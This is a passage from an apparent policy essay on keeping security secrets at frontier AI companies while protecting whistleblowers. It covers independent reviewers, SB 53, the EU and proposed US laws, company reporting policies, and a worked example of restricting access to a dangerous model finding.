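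When even the existence of a danger is sensitive, a company could use an independent reviewer with security clearance, who is outside management, can see all the evidence, and tells staff only whether the restriction is justified. Britain's intelligence agencies have had a similar role since 1987, a staff counsellor from outside the agencies to whom officers can take worries about their work. Delaney and colleagues propose a related arrangement for regulators, in which developers would describe their defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because a published description could help a malicious insider.

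A reviewer helps only if staff believe the reviewer is independent, which is difficult when the company pays that person. David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997 even though the role of counsellor already existed.

Defining secrets narrowly makes each label more informative, and an expiry date saves staff from guarding facts that no longer matter. American presidential orders have long required both. They list the kinds of information that officials may classify, forbid classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and require a date or event that ends the classification. Inspectors still found a lot of doubtful classification, so good definitions achieve little unless somebody checks how people use them.

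Project Zero is stricter about dates. It normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details even if the flaw remains. The deadline presses the maker to act, but publication helps attackers if the flaw hasn't been fixed. An AI company could safely keep training methods secret for only a short time, since many are outdated within months, but model weights need protection for as long as the model is dangerous.

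### Applying them

Exempting executives from a security rule leads other staff to see the rule as a matter of rank. American nuclear power plants avoid this by randomly testing everyone who may enter the protected area unescorted, including managers, for drugs and alcohol. By contrast, former CIA director David Petraeus received probation and a $100,000 fine in 2015 for giving notebooks of highly classified information to his biographer, and lawyers for less senior leakers complained that their clients faced prison for less serious disclosures. There is little direct evidence that equal treatment reduces breaches, but it has almost no drawbacks beyond irritating executives.

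Written reasons for discipline let an employee answer the accusation and let colleagues see that a rule exists. Lind, Greenberg and colleagues interviewed nearly 1,000 people who had lost their jobs. About 1% of those who felt the process was fair had sued for wrongful dismissal, compared with 17% of those who felt it was unfair. People who sued may have remembered their treatment as worse than it was, and the study measured lawsuits rather than leaks. But a dismissed engineer still knows the company's research secrets, so the company has good reason to avoid a dismissal that feels unfair. In October 2026, according to one dismissed researcher, OpenAI gave its reasons only verbally.

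Government agencies give written reasons for refusing security clearances, even though their secrets are far more sensitive than an AI company's. Under a 1995 executive order, an American official or contractor who is refused a clearance receives an explanation as detailed as national security allows. They can reply, bring a lawyer and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The process is only partly independent, because the agency appoints the panel and, since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, the separate board that hears federal employees' appeals cannot review whether the refusal was right. Still, an AI company could adopt the same process immediately.

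Appeals can take months, so in an emergency the company should suspend access without waiting for the outcome. If it keeps the employee on full pay and sets a deadline for the appeal, the company bears the cost of a slow decision, and the employee loses less if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

Finally, a safe channel for safety concerns gives worried employees an alternative to going to a journalist. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied the internal reporting systems of more than 900 American public companies and found that those with more reports tended to have fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. A high number of reports may therefore mean that staff trust the channel. However, the data covers all kinds of misconduct, and well-run companies may have both more reports and fewer lawsuits.

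Complaint channels can also be abused. An employee who expects to be dismissed can file a weak complaint and then call the dismissal retaliation, and one with a grudge can accuse a rival. Written grounds for its decisions are the company's best protection, because they show what it knew and when. How much this matters depends on the law.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most specific American law. According to the text on FindLaw, developers of frontier (the most advanced) models may not adopt any rule or contract that stops certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI safety law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists, and can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague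 with power to investigate.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and tell officers and directors about reports every quarter, leaving out any director accused in the report. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law still allows companies to discipline someone for unrelated conduct.

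The protection is narrow. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, a risk is catastrophic only if it threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The provisions on catastrophic risk cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, though an older law protects other employees who report illegal acts. SB 53 covers only people with employment contracts under California law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, and a California State Assembly analysis records that legislators removed contractors from the bill. Outside evaluators such as METR are not permitted recipients either, so a researcher who tells an evaluator too much can't rely on these provisions.

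Whoever receives the reports also has to understand them. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that the attorney general's office must be able to test whether a model could really help make a bioweapon, and says the office has announced it is hiring an AI expert.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, and lets them report directly to an authority. They may go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. But the report must concern a breach of the law, and Delaney and colleagues note that the AI Act does not specify whether it covers a company's internal use of a model. An engineer worried about an unreleased model therefore can't be sure of protection.

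US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, praise the bill for protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly identical protections and extend them to contractors. No such federal law appears to have passed by early December 2026.

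| | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Not covered | Covered | Covered in the 2026 amendment |
| Danger that breaks no law | Only if catastrophic | Not covered | Covered if substantial and specific |
| Going to the press | Not covered | Covered in limited cases | Not the main purpose; aimed at internal and official reports |

These laws weaken security slightly by creating exceptions to secrecy. When an employee reports to an attorney general, a few more officials learn the information. A company that forbids such reports gains little protection against spies and gives a worried employee one more reason to go to a newspaper.

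### What the companies promise

Company policies can go further than the law, and the published ones differ mostly in scope. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy covers many kinds of concerns, offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. Anthropic's anonymous channel, set out in its Responsible Scaling Policy, is for reporting breaches of that policy. Anthropic also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop staff from raising safety concerns. Google DeepMind's staff are covered by the code of conduct of its parent company, Alphabet, which forbids retaliation but was written for all kinds of misconduct, from bribery to harassment.

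The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing a policy lets outsiders compare the company's promises with its conduct, but OpenAI's experience since then shows that people can still disagree about whether the company kept them. None of these policies gives staff an outsider with access to the secrets themselves, as the British counsellor has.

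### Rules that come from outside

Regulators may eventually set many of the security rules that staff have to accept, and the companies have to accept those rules first. In a RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Each regime needed a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. Firms were more likely to see a regime as legitimate and comply with it when its requirements were proportionate to their risk and resources and the people affected had a say.

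Mitch and colleagues then compared four options for AI, and their ratings show what acceptance can cost:

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Approval needed to sell to government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

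An industry-run scheme could give firms a sense of ownership, so that they follow its rules more sincerely, but it would probably need lenient rules to attract members. Similarly, researchers who write their own company's access policy could follow it more sincerely but make it more lenient. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest giving staff a say in how a rule works while having someone who isn't inconvenienced by it set the level of protection.

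### A rule for twenty people

Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, and a tester finds that an unreleased model can plan attacks on the control systems of water plants. The head of security wants only 20 people to know about the finding.

The company should restrict access within the hour, because consulting people first would let the news spread. It chooses the twenty people by task, including those who will repair the safeguards, test the repair, check the logs and decide about release, plus an independent reviewer. The list includes the chief executive but leaves out executives with no part in that work. The same log records what everyone on the list opens, including the chief executive.

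The other 1,980 staff get a short notice saying that the company has restricted one set of test results for security reasons, that the restriction ends in 30 days unless the reviewer agrees to renew it, and how to ask for access. The notice doesn't mention the water plants. Some staff will guess that the model did something alarming, which is a drawback, but they would probably have guessed it anyway once twenty colleagues stopped talking about their work. The reviewer confirms that the reason is genuine and that the company isn't hiding a failure from regulators.

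Thirty people ask for access. At twenty minutes each, their requests take ten hours of somebody's time, and they stay excluded until they get an answer. Suppose that five turn out to have skills the repair needs. Admitting them raises the risk of a leak, but also the chance that somebody notices a flaw in the repair. With invented figures of a 0.1% chance that each person lets the secret slip and a 5% chance that each spots the flaw, the results are:

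| People who know | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone spots the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 64% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 72% |
| 2,000 | 86% | Almost 100% |

Letting in the five extra people raises the chance of a leak by about half a percentage point and the chance of catching a flaw by about eight points. It is therefore worthwhile unless a leak would be more than about 17 times as bad as an unnoticed flaw. For a method of attacking water plants, it might well be. In that case the company should refuse the appeals, which it can do even after a fair hearing, or show the five people only the part of the repair they need to check.

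If one of the twenty tells a friend on another team, the company immediately suspends their access, explains why in writing and lets someone outside the security team hear their side. If one of them believes the company will release the model without fixing the flaw, they can report this to the reviewer and then to the attorney general. The notice has to state that right plainly, because a rule forbidding such a report would probably violate SB 53. A contractor among the twenty would not have the same protection, so the company would have to promise it in their contract.
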